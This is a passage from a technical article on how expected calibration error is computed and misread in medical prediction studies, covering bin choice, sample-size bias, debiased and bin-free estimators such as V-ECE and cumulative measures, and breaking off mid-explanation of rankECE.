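In a non-random sample of 17 medical papers from 2026 that use ECE, at least 11 state both the number and the type of bins. Another, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), compares several numbers of bins.

Ten equal-width bins are the most common choice. Nayak and Panicker (2026), in *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, use them for breast cancer and also check which bins hold few samples. The FHIR study of patients getting worse in hospital uses the same bins, as do *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026), *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* and *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*. The brain tumour paper sorts patients by the model's confidence in its most likely class, so its ECE measures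 how closely that confidence matches the model's accuracy, which is different from the calibration of the predicted probability of a particular disease.

Small studies tend to use fewer bins. *Deep Learning for the Detection of Corneal Perforation* had only 30 patients in each test fold, four or five with a perforation, and used five equal-width bins because ten would have left some empty or nearly empty. *Cardio-respiratory deep learning model to predict hospital admission* also used five for its 118 patients. By contrast, *TwinTrack* (2026) used 50 equal-width bins on images of the pancreas. Equal-mass bins are less common. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* used 15 of them to avoid empty bins, and Liang, May and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Discrimination*, used five for 60 kidney cancer patients, with 12 in each.

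Other papers, including *A calibration-aware hierarchical CNN-SWIN fusion framework for robust Cross-Dataset brain MRI analysis*, define ECE for "M" bins without giving the number in the definition. The formula printed in *Q-AVOA-net* mistakenly has a plus sign instead of a minus, which would give the radiographs an error of 0.176. Most papers print the absolute value, which shows that the gaps are not squared. Readers need both the number and type of bins to compare two ECE values, since changing only the type changed the radiograph result from 0.024 to 0.014.

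### Predicting the prevalence for everyone

Better binning and more data would not remove every weakness of ECE, because some belong to the true calibration error as well.

A model that predicts the prevalence for every patient has a true calibration error of 0, even though it cannot tell patients apart. A model that predicts every patient's true probability also gets 0, so ECE is not strictly proper. Van Calster and colleagues mark ECE as strictly proper in a table in the preprint of their 2024 guidance, which contradicts their own definition. Hartline and colleagues show that in a real sample, a constant prediction can have a lower expected ECE than the true probabilities, which makes ECE improper.

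Exploiting this does not require knowing the prevalence. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never raises its ECE, whatever the outcomes. For the radiographs, giving every patient the average prediction of 9.0% would lower ECE from 0.024 to 0.004. The Brier score would rise from 0.0641 to 0.0786 because the new predictions do not distinguish between patients.

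Manokhin and Grønhaug found the same problem when they compared 21 classifiers on real datasets. One classifier ignored its inputs and always predicted the class frequencies. It had the best average rank, 3.16, on the global version of the Estimated Calibration Index (ECI), a measure closely related to ECE, but only three classifiers tended to do worse on log loss.

### Losing the direction of the error

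Because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. If the radiograph model overestimated wherever it now underestimates, and vice versa, its ECE would still be 0.024. The direction matters to patients because an estimate that is too low can lead to a missed disease, and one that is too high can lead to an unnecessary operation.

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had an ECE of 0.091 in the test on 894 women. Its average prediction was about 0.090 below the prevalence. The two figures are so close that almost all of the error must be underestimation. But a reader could not tell from the ECE alone whether surgeons using the model would miss cancers or operate too often.

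A simple remedy is to add up overestimates and underestimates separately. For the radiographs, the totals are 0.014 and 0.010. Their sum is the ECE, and their difference is the error in the average prediction. The ECI, as Manokhin and Grønhaug describe it, also has separate indices for predictions that are too high and too low. It divides each bin's gap by the largest gap possible at that prediction and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect score is 1. The radiograph model would score 0.80 where its predictions are too high and 0.99 elsewhere.

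### Small groups at high risk

Only 60% of the 40 patients with a prediction of 80% had the finding, but this gap adds just 0.008 to ECE. The 200 patients with a prediction of 10% add more, 0.010, even though their gap is a quarter of the size, because there are five times as many of them. If none of the 40 had the finding, ECE would be 0.048. That is still below the 0.05 threshold for high accuracy in the Brazilian heart failure study and the 0.10 that *MultiCaRe-Thorax* takes as a sign of reasonable calibration.

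The same thing happened with real images in *TwinTrack*. Recalibration moved the calibration curve much closer to the diagonal, but ECE hardly changed, because most of the improvement was in a part of the scale with few predictions. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 for the radiographs. It cannot be smaller than ECE on the same bins, but *Project Hermes* (2026) reports a maximum calibration error of 0.06 and an ECE of 0.09.

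Weighting by the number of patients is reasonable if an error of a given size harms all patients equally, but the harm depends on the threshold for treatment, and ECE is the same whatever the threshold. If doctors treat patients with a predicted risk of 12% or more, the error at 80% changes no decisions, while the smaller error at 10% leaves 200 patients untreated even though their actual risk is 15%. If the threshold is 70%, the error at 80% is the one that leads to wrong treatment.

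*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises the related concern that one wildly wrong prediction may barely affect ECE, even when it concerns a patient's disease. This is true, but it's a weak reason to prefer the Brier score, which has the same problem. If one of the 700 low-risk patients without the finding had received a prediction of 100%, both measures would have risen by about 0.001.

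### Errors among patients with the same prediction

Errors that cancel among patients who share a prediction would stay hidden even if every possible prediction had its own bin. In the earlier example, the prediction of 20% was wrong for both men and women, but the true calibration error is 0. Machine learning researchers use "grouping loss" for the difference between calibration among patients who share a prediction and strong calibration.

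*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an extreme case with two equally common kinds of input, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. A model that predicts 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead predicted 49.9% for the first kind and 50.1% for the second, its predictions would be slightly closer to the outcomes, and its Brier score would fall from 0.250 to 0.249. But the true calibration error would jump from 0 to 0.499, because the outcome would never occur among inputs given 49.9% and would always occur among those given 50.1%. Binned ECE would rise only if a bin boundary fell between the two predictions.

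### When it is right to ignore discrimination

ECE does not measure discrimination, though this may not be a fair criticism of a calibration measure. Van Calster and colleagues prefer to assess calibration and discrimination separately because poor calibration and poor discrimination, like poor reliability and poor resolution, need different fixes. The Brier score combines these problems unless someone decomposes it.

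This defence holds when a paper reports discrimination for the same predictions and nobody chooses a model by ECE alone. In the kidney cancer study by Liang and colleagues, the model with the lowest ECE (0.063) used only measurements of the tumour's shape and texture. Its AUROC was 0.766 and its Brier score 0.186. A model that combined these measurements with the scan itself had a higher ECE (0.106) but the best AUROC (0.827) and Brier score (0.150). With 60 test patients, the difference in ECE could easily be due to chance. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* reports both ECE and the Brier score and uses the Brier score when the two conflict, which seems a sensible rule for choosing between models.

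A low ECE is hard to interpret on its own, and adding the AUROC does not always help. Suppose the radiograph model's four predictions were replaced with 8.5%, 8.6%, 8.7% and 8.8%, in the same order. The AUROC would stay at 0.83. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 patients would fall in the first bin and ECE would drop to 0.0006, yet a patient with a 60% risk would be told 8.8%. With ten equal-mass bins, ECE would be 0.092. The Brier score would also show the problem, rising to 0.0784, almost exactly the score for predicting the prevalence for everyone.

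## How bin count and sample size change the ECE estimate

Changing only the type of bin raised the ECE of the squeezed radiograph predictions from 0.0006 to 0.092. Binned ECE can be lower or higher than the true calibration error. In wide bins, overestimates and underestimates can cancel, which makes ECE too low. In bins with few patients, the average prediction and the observed rate differ by chance. ECE takes the absolute values of these differences, so they add up and make it too high. Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer patients in each bin.

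The net effect is the estimation bias, which is the average ECE over repeated samples minus the true calibration error. It can be positive or negative, depending on the model, the bins and the number of patients.

### Wide bins hide errors

With unlimited data, the only error left in binned ECE comes from cancellation within bins. Let g(p) be the observed frequency minus the prediction among patients who receive the prediction p. The true calibration error within a bin is the average of |g(p)| over its patients. Binned ECE averages g(p) before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative differences can cancel.

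Jensen's inequality covers this change of order. For any convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, the function of an average is at most the average of the function. The absolute value is convex, so in every bin

|average of g(p)| ≤ average of |g(p)|

Multiplying both sides by the bin's share of patients and summing over all bins shows that the binned error cannot exceed the true error. The same argument works for squared gaps. It also shows that splitting a bin in two can never lower the binned error.

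For absolute gaps, the two sides are equal when g(p) has the same sign throughout the bin. Cancellation therefore happens only in bins where the calibration curve crosses the diagonal. If a model overestimates every risk, a single bin gives the full calibration error. If it is overconfident in the usual way, with low predictions too low and high ones too high, the curve crosses the diagonal once, and only the bin containing that crossing underestimates the error.

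In Kumar and colleagues' worst case, the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. They spread predictions evenly from, say, 49% to 51% and choose the outcomes after fixing the bins. In a bin with a mean prediction of 50%, every patient in the lower half of the bin has the finding and nobody in the upper half does. The observed frequency is also 50%, so the gap is 0. But the true frequency at any single prediction is either 0% or 100%, at least 49 percentage points from that prediction.

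No plausible medical model behaves like this, because the finding would have to appear and vanish as the prediction rose by fractions of a percentage point. The example proves only that a low binned ECE cannot guarantee a low true error without assumptions about the calibration curve. It also depends on one set of bins, and moving the boundaries would reveal the error.

Kumar and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on photographs from the ImageNet collection. They recalibrated it on 20,000 photographs, used 5,000 more to place equal-mass bins, and measured the error on another 25,000. The calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. These figures use squared gaps, but the error computed from absolute gaps also grew with more bins. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs, the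 results for absolute gaps were inconclusive.

### Few patients per bin create errors

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and n patients in one bin all have predictions near p. The number who have the finding varies from sample to sample, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, so the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 patients and a prediction of 20%, that is 4 percentage points.

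If the observed frequency follows a bell curve around p, its average distance from p is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. So the average gap in this bin is about 3.2 points, although the true gap is 0. The observed frequency is above p as often as below it, but these deviations don't cancel out because ECE uses the absolute value of the gap.

With N patients in B equal-mass bins, each bin holds N/B patients. If all predictions are near p, every bin has the same expected gap, and so does their weighted average:

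expected binned ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)) × √(B/N)

The table gives the result for predictions near 20%. The true calibration error is 0 in every cell.

| Bins | 200 patients | 1,000 patients | 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Halving the chance error takes four times as many patients or a quarter as many bins. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model must be tested on about 400 patients before its average ECE falls to 0.05, the cut-off for high accuracy in the Brazilian heart failure study. The same model could miss that cut-off on 200 patients and easily meet it on 10,000. If researchers compare ECE between two groups of very different size, such as patients with lighter and darker skin, the model can look worse calibrated for the smaller group only because that group has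 fewer patients.

### Checking published values against chance

A reader can estimate the chance error from figures that many papers report. The expected Brier score of a perfectly calibrated model is the average of p(1 − p), so the Brier score can stand in for that term:

0.8 × √(Brier score × B/N)

This is an approximate upper limit on the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with that Brier score. The limit also holds when bins differ in size, because unequal bins and varied predictions can only lower the average.

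The study of 118 emergency patients used five bins and reported a Brier score of 0.161, which gives a limit of 0.066. Its ECE was 0.094, so some miscalibration is likely, but much of that value could be due to chance. The kidney cancer study had 60 patients and also used five bins. The model with the lowest ECE had an ECE of 0.063 and a limit of 0.099, while the model that ranked patients best had an ECE of 0.106 and a limit of 0.089. Neither ECE is clearly different from what perfect calibration would produce.

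Even if the four predicted probabilities were exactly right, binned ECE for the 1,000 radiographs in the worked example would average 0.011 by chance. The measured ECE was 0.024, which means that the absolute differences between expected and actual cases add up to 24. Chance alone would give about 11, with a standard deviation of about 4, so this model is probably miscalibrated. With only 100 radiographs in the same proportions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.036, so an ECE of 0.024 would not be evidence of miscalibration.

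### Where the approximation fails

The formula with a single p assumes that all predictions are similar. When they vary, using the average prediction as p usually gives too high a value. For the radiographs, where the average prediction is 9%, it gives 0.014 instead of the correct 0.011. Calculating the expected gap for each bin from its own mean prediction and number of patients corrects this.

The bell curve also fits poorly when most bins contain no cases. With 20 patients per bin and a probability of 0.5%, the formula gives 0.013, while an exact calculation gives 0.009. The fit is good for more common findings. At a probability of 20%, the formula's result is within 3% of the exact value even with four patients per bin.

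The formula also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. If a dataset contains several images of each patient, or counts every pixel of a scan as a separate case, it holds less information than N independent cases would, so the chance error is larger.

The formula applies to a perfectly calibrated model, and chance adds less to the ECE of a poorly calibrated one. Suppose a bin has 100 patients and the true frequency is 20%. If the model predicts 20%, the true gap is zero but the measured gap averages 3.2 points, as before. If it predicts 24%, the true gap is 4 points and the measured gap averages 4.7. If it predicts 28%, the true gap is 8 and the measured gap averages 8.1. When the true gap is large, the measured difference rarely changes sign, so taking its absolute value has little effect and chance errors in the two directions nearly cancel on average. Subtracting the formula's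 value from the reported ECE of a poorly calibrated model would therefore overcorrect, which is why corrected estimators use more careful methods.

### Both errors in one example

Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the fraction of patients with a prediction of p who have the finding is 0.1 + 0.8p. The model is overconfident, since 10% of patients with a prediction of 0 have the finding and 10% of those with a prediction of 1 do not. Its true calibration error is 0.050. The table shows the average ECE with equal-mass bins, calculated using the bell-curve approximation.

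| Bins | 200 patients | 1,000 patients | 10,000 patients | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

With a single bin, the ECE estimate approaches zero as the sample grows, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. Two bins work well here only because their boundary falls at 50%, where the errors change sign. With five bins, cancellation in the middle bin lowers the estimate by 0.002. With more bins, nearly all of the error comes from chance, and with 20 bins and 200 patients the estimate is more than double the true value.

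For a calibration curve this simple, at the sample sizes of most medical studies, extra bins add more error to the ECE estimate than they remove. A curve that crosses the diagonal several times would need more bins.

### What the image experiments found

Roelofs and colleagues measured these biases by simulation in 2022, starting from the outputs of ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted a smooth distribution to its confidence in the most likely class, and a smooth curve to how often that class was correct at each confidence level. They treated these fitted curves as the truth, which gave them a known calibration error. They then drew 1,000 artificial datasets and measured how far the average estimate was from the known error.

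Those classifier designs date from around 2016 and 2017, and none of the photographs is medical, so we can infer little about a current radiology model from the sizes of the errors. The experiments are still useful because they compared the usual estimate with a known answer.

One simulation used a perfectly calibrated model with confidences resembling those of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each dataset had 200 cases, grouped into 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, the ECE estimate was systematically far above the true value of 0. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as the true calibration error grew, so very different models could get the same estimate. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the predictions were distributed.

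These experiments used squared gaps, for which the chance error has a slightly different formula. In a perfectly calibrated model, the expected squared gap in a bin of n patients is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the predicted risk. Weighting this by the bin's share of all patients, n/N, gives p(1 − p)/N, which doesn't depend on n. If predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p(1 − p) averages about 1/6, so with 15 bins and 5,000 cases the square root of the sum across bins is 0.022. This agrees with the simulations, in which the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by 2% at this sample size.

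Part of the ImageNet rise from 0.02 to at least 0.04 may be chance error rather than newly exposed miscalibration. By the same calculation, a perfectly calibrated model tested on 25,000 photographs with 100 bins could have an average error of up to 0.03 on the squared-gap measure. Kumar and colleagues do not mention correcting their result for chance.

### Equal-mass or equal-width bins

Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE estimates were consistently less biased with equal-mass bins than with equal-width bins. Image classifiers' confidence scores are often close to 1, so most cases fall in the top equal-width bin and the few others are scattered across the rest. The observed frequencies in those sparse bins are very unreliable.

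Squaring the gaps makes this problem worse. A bin near 50% adds 0.25/N to the expected total even if it holds one case, compared with about 0.01/N for a bin near 99%. Nearly all equal-mass bins are close to 99%, so chance adds little to their total. With the absolute gaps that medical papers normally use, a sparse bin has less influence, so the advantage of equal-mass bins may be smaller. Even with squared gaps, the advantage was smaller for the ImageNet classifiers, whose confidences were less concentrated.

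Equal-mass bins can also hide errors among the few patients at high risk. This happened when five equal-mass bins were used for the radiographs, where equal-width bins gave the better result.

### Consequences for choosing and testing models

The bias matters in practice if it changes which model or method a team chooses. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on each of the ten classifiers:

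- histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin;
- isotonic regression;
- temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities.

The method with the lowest ordinary binned estimate was the right one for three of the ten classifiers. When the team used its own estimator, which adjusts the number of bins to the data, the method with the lowest estimate was the right one for seven.

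Nobody knew the true calibration error of these classifiers, so "right" here means the method that did best when judged by smooth curves fitted to the data. Ten classifiers trained on three image collections are also a small sample. Still, the result shows that changing the estimator alone can change which method an analyst picks.

They also asked how many cases it takes to detect miscalibration. They set a threshold that a perfectly calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time, then counted how often miscalibrated models stayed below it. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. On this basis, most of the medical test sets described so far are too small to rule out an error of several percentage points, though the exact limits depend on the predictions and the shape of the calibration curve.

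Small samples are also a problem during training, because some methods try to reduce calibration error on one batch at a time, and a batch may contain only 128 examples. With 15 bins and predictions near 20%, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.11 in a batch of that size. Roelofs and colleagues consider training on such estimates potentially flawed when batches are much smaller than about 1,000 examples.

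### The cube-root rule

The simulations showed that the best number of bins grows with sample size, but they did not give a rule for choosing it. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived one in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* by bounding the two errors separately.

They assume that predictions are continuous and that the calibration curve has a maximum steepness L, so that observed frequency never changes more than L times as fast as the prediction. A bin of width 1/B can then hide only a limited amount of error. For equal-width bins, the average size of the total error is at most

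(1 + L)/B + √(2B × ln 2/N)

The first term is the limit on cancellation and falls as B rises. The second is the limit on chance error and grows with the square root of B/N, like the formula for a perfectly calibrated model. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives

B = (2(1 + L)² × N/ln 2)^(1/3)

The best number of bins is proportional to the cube root of the number of patients, so it doubles when a study has eight times as many patients. If ten bins suit 200 patients, 20 suit 1,600 and 40 suit 12,800. With the best number of bins, halving the limit on the error also takes eight times as many patients. Equal-mass bins have a slightly different limit but follow the same rule.

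The rule describes how the number of bins should grow with sample size, but it is much less helpful for choosing the number itself. With L = 1 and 1,000 patients, the formula gives about 23 bins and guarantees only that the average error will be at most 0.27, which is larger than almost any ECE in a medical paper. The bound is this large because it must hold for every calibration curve that satisfies the assumption, including ones that cross the diagonal many times. For the overconfident model in the table, 20 bins were already too many at that sample size, and Roelofs and colleagues found that four or fewer were best when the model was perfectly calibrated.

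Futami and Fujisawa also show that a smoother calibration curve does not make the binned estimate converge faster, because grouping different predictions together introduces error. They also note that the average binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true calibration error. If a paper reports an ECE of 0.03, the true error could therefore be higher or lower.

### Tests of bin sensitivity in 2026

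The choice of bins affects ECE much more in some applications than in others. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* studies models that label every pixel of an image or every small block of a three-dimensional scan. The data included brain MRI scans of patients with tumours, street scenes and aerial photographs of roads. Recomputing ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins for several recalibration methods changed the values only marginally and did not change the ranking of the methods.

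The paper does not explain this stability, but the number of pixels is one likely reason. With a million independent pixels, 50 bins and predictions near 20%, the chance error would be about 0.002. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real error is higher, but probably still small. Easy background pixels also dominate ECE in the brain scans, and most of them probably fall in the highest-confidence bins however fine the bins are. The test did not include five or ten bins, the numbers most medical studies use. ECE may not be as stable in a study with one prediction per patient.

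Language models that state their confidence as a number often use only a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 different values. The most common ratings were 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary could move a large share of the answers into a different bin.

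Dai and Wang tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, on general knowledge. They report in their text that its ECE shifted by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their table shows a larger change, from 0.082 to 0.102, or 24%. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, a model from Meta, ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.145, or 26%. Switching from ten equal-width bins to ten equal-mass bins changed GPT-5.2's ECE even more, from 0.082 to 0.051.

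Some of the rise between 10 and 20 bins was to be expected, because doubling the number of equal-width bins cuts each one in half, which can raise ECE or leave it unchanged but never lower it. Equal-mass bins are harder to form when values repeat. If 40% of answers have a confidence of 95, the analyst must either split identical answers across several bins or accept bins of unequal size. A simpler solution is to give each common value its own bin, as in the radiograph example. The same would apply to a language model that states a patient's risk in round numbers.

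The rankings were also stable in Dai and Wang's study, which compared confidence scales running from 0 to 20, 0 to 50 and 0 to 100. In the cases they tabulate, the shortest scale had the lowest ECE and the longest had the highest, whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. So ECE can sometimes be used for comparisons on the same questions even when its value is unreliable. Such comparisons are less safe when two models distribute their predictions differently, because the bias in ECE then differs between them.

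More data and better-chosen bins reduce these problems but do not remove them. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, point out that no method can estimate the true calibration error accurately for every possible calibration curve, however many patients there are. Any method therefore has to assume something about the curve, but it can do so without bins. Their measure, for example, compares patients with neighbouring predictions.

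## Estimates of calibration error that avoid fixed bins

Suppose half of all patients have a finding and the other half don't. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has a true calibration error of 0. If it instead predicts 0.501 for the patients with the finding and 0.499 for the rest, its predictions are slightly better, but its true calibration error rises to 0.499. No estimator can remove this jump, because it is in the true error itself.

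Binned ECE can change greatly with the number of bins. Suppose a model predicts 0.499 for half the patients, none of whom have the condition, and 0.501 for the other half, all of whom do. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two halves and gives an ECE of 0.499. With fifteen bins, all the patients fall in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, where the mean prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.5, so ECE is 0. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* that in such a case ECE depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

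The true error jumps because it compares each prediction only with the outcomes of patients who received exactly that prediction. A neural network gives almost every patient a different prediction, so Błasiok and colleagues expect the true error to greatly overstate how far such a model is from calibration.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

No method can estimate the true calibration error for every possible calibration curve. For example, a model's predictions might vary but all be very close to 0.5. In one population, every patient has a true probability of 0.5, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, a coin toss has fixed the outcome for each exact prediction in advance, so everyone with a prediction of 0.50013 might have the finding while nobody with 0.50014 does. The true calibration error there is about 0.5. But if no two patients in a sample share a prediction,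 the outcomes from either population look like a series of coin tosses, and no calculation can tell the two populations apart.

Chatterjee and Barber state the limit exactly for the squared calibration error, the average of (c(p) − p)². Suppose a model's predictions can take every value in some interval around m. Then for any estimator and any number of patients, there is a population in which the average estimate is wrong by at least m(1 − m)/2. At m = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, halfway between 0 and 0.25, the squared calibration errors of the two populations above.

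*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives a method for computing an upper limit on the calibration error that holds with high probability, assuming the calibration curve rises and falls only by a limited total amount. This assumption still allows very erratic curves, so the limit is useful only with a lot of data. The paper therefore also gives a limit for smoother curves, whose first two derivatives are bounded.

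### Subtracting the chance error

The debiased squared estimator keeps the bins but removes the error that comes from having few patients in them. The expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of the observed frequency. The data provide an estimate of that variance, which the method subtracts:

debiased squared error = Σ (nₖ/N) × [(oₖ − pₖ)² − oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

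For the 40 radiographs with a prediction of 0.80, the squared gap is 0.040 and the correction is 0.24/39 = 0.006. For the 700 with a prediction of 0.02, the correction is 0.00003. This is the Ferro and Fricker correction that lowered the model's reliability term, and it lowers the square root of that term from 0.052 to 0.046.

The estimate can be negative. If ten patients have a prediction of 20% and two of them have the finding, the gap is 0 and the result for that bin is −0.018. Setting negative results to 0 would bring back some of the bias, because they offset others that are too high.

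Kumar and colleagues proved that the correction also reduces the number of patients needed. To estimate a binned model's squared calibration error to within 50%, the uncorrected method needs a sample roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the corrected method needs one roughly proportional to the square root of that number. The correction helps because it removes most of the bias, which adds up across bins, and leaves mostly random error, which partly cancels. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs with 10 or 100 bins per class, the corrected estimates were much closer to the error measured on all 7,000 test images, especially with many bins or few images.

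The correction does not account for overestimates and underestimates that cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model. They fit a smooth recalibration curve, sort its outputs into equal-mass bins, and replace each output with the average for its bin. The new model gives the same prediction for every case in a bin, so calibration errors no longer cancel within bins and its true calibration error can be measured. With 100 bins per class and 1,000 images for recalibration, the method's calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 35% lower than that of histogram binning. Averaging makes the predictions coarser, which can slightly worsen the Brier score.

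Kumar and colleagues offer only a rule of thumb for absolute gaps, which medical papers normally use. The rule worked well in their experiments, but they could not prove any guarantee for it.

### Letting the data set the number of bins

The monotonic sweep of Roelofs and colleagues assumes that the finding is at least as common among patients with higher predictions as among those with lower ones. It starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number by one at a time until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next. If this first happens with five bins, for example because the frequency is 20% in the second bin and 18% in the third, the method computes ECE with four bins.

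Roelofs and colleagues justify the assumption with a result that, with unlimited data, models trained by maximum likelihood, the usual method, should have calibration curves that never fall. They also assume that the test data resemble the training data. This second assumption is doubtful when researchers test a model at another hospital, where calibration most needs checking.

In their simulations of image classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins. They also chose the right recalibration method more often with the sweep than with ordinary ECE. But for perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was clearly better. The sweep adds up absolute or squared gaps without correcting for chance, so its average is above 0 even when the true error is 0. It can also stop too early, because a single chance reversal between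 two bins is enough to end it.

### Smoothed curves

Instead of sorting patients into bins, an analyst can fit a smooth calibration curve ĉ through their outcomes and measure how far it is from the diagonal. Austin and Steyerberg's integrated calibration index (2019) is the average distance over the patients in the test set:

integrated calibration index = (1/N) × Σ |ĉ(pᵢ) − pᵢ|

The curve usually comes from local regression, which estimates the outcome frequency at each prediction mainly from patients with similar predictions. The index therefore assumes that this frequency changes gradually with the prediction. It has the same meaning as ECE, and it summarises a curve that readers can inspect on a calibration plot.

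The analyst still has to choose how much to smooth. Too much smoothing hides real errors, as wide bins do, while too little lets the curve follow random variation, which the index then counts as miscalibration. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *V-ECE* that binned ECE and smoothed indices share this weakness because both fit a curve to the test data (a step function, for binned ECE) and then measure its distance from the predictions on the same data.

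A poor choice of smoothing can bias the estimate more than binning does. Roelofs and colleagues tested a different smoothed estimator, based on kernel density estimation, with an automatic rule for the amount of smoothing. Of the estimators they compared, it had the smallest bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the largest for realistic ones. They think the rule suited the artificial data its inventors had tested it on but failed on the very uneven predictions of real classifiers.

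### Running totals

Cumulative measures need neither bins nor smoothing. The analyst sorts patients by prediction, keeps a running total of actual minus expected cases, and divides the total's largest absolute value by the number of patients. Roelofs and colleagues describe one such measure, which Gupta and colleagues based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for comparing two distributions.

For the radiographs, the running total is 0 after the patients with a prediction of 0.02, +10 after those with 0.10, +4 after those with 0.40, and −4 at the end. The largest value is 10, so the measure is 0.010. This is lower than the ECE of 0.024 because the shortage and surplus of cases in different ranges partly cancel. Chatterjee and Barber mention a variant called cutoff calibration, which is the largest difference over any continuous range of predictions. Here it is 0.014, from the range covering 0.40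 and 0.80, where the predictions implied 14 more cases than occurred.

These measures need no assumption about the curve, because they only compare the predicted and actual numbers of cases over ranges of predictions. Their chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, however many different predictions there are. Even if the radiograph model were perfectly calibrated, though, its final total would have a standard deviation of about 7 cases, so a largest value of 10 is weak evidence of miscalibration.

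A cumulative measure also jumps when predictions change slightly. In the opening example, the measure is 0 when every prediction is 0.5. If the predictions are instead 0.499 and 0.501, the running total is furthest from zero after the first half of the patients, and the measure is 0.25.

### The loss that recalibration removes

Like the reliability term, the squared calibration error is the most that any recalibration could reduce the expected Brier score. An analyst can therefore estimate it by fitting a recalibration method to some patients and measuring how much it lowers the score on others. A badly fitted method lowers the score less, or raises it, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true value.

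With the Brier score, this works only for squared error. V-ECE, the estimator of Berta and colleagues, extends it to the absolute error that ECE is meant to measure. It has three steps:

1. Split the test patients into five groups, and fit a recalibration method to four of them.
2. For each patient in the fifth group, note whether the method would raise or lower her prediction p. Record y − p if it would raise the prediction, p − y if it would lower it, and 0 if it would leave it alone.
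3. Repeat with each group held out, average the recorded values, and replace a negative average with 0.

Suppose 15% of the patients with a prediction of 10% have the finding. The recorded values average +0.05, the correct gap, if the recalibration method raises the prediction by any amount, and −0.05 if it wrongly lowers it. So the method only has to get the direction right. This is hardest where the gap is small, but a mistake there has little effect on the estimate.

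The same calculation can give separate totals for overconfidence and underconfidence, both defined by the outcome the model considers more likely. In the example, the model is 90% sure that patients do not have the finding, but only 85% of them are free of it. Berta and colleagues would call the model overconfident, although a doctor would say that it underestimates the risk.

They tested V-ECE on 176 classifiers, eight for each of 22 datasets, with between 915 and 10,177 test cases. So that the true calibration error would be known, they used a separate AI model to learn each classifier's calibration curve, treated that curve as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. Most estimators that fit a curve to the test data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the trials. Versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. The standard version was the most accurate for squared error, though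 it was statistically tied with another version.

For absolute error, the advantage was much smaller. A version of V-ECE with a simple recalibration curve performed best by a small margin, and the standard version was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. Estimators fitted to the test data were better than V-ECE at ranking the eight models for a dataset by absolute error. A typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the test provides little evidence about badly calibrated models. V-ECE appears most useful as a cautious estimate, since a clearly positive value is unlikely to result from bias.

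### Comparing neighbouring patients

The rankECE of Chatterjee and Barber estimates the squared calibration error without bins or a fitted curve. The analyst sorts patients by prediction, multiplies each patient's error by the next patient's, adds up the products and divides by N:

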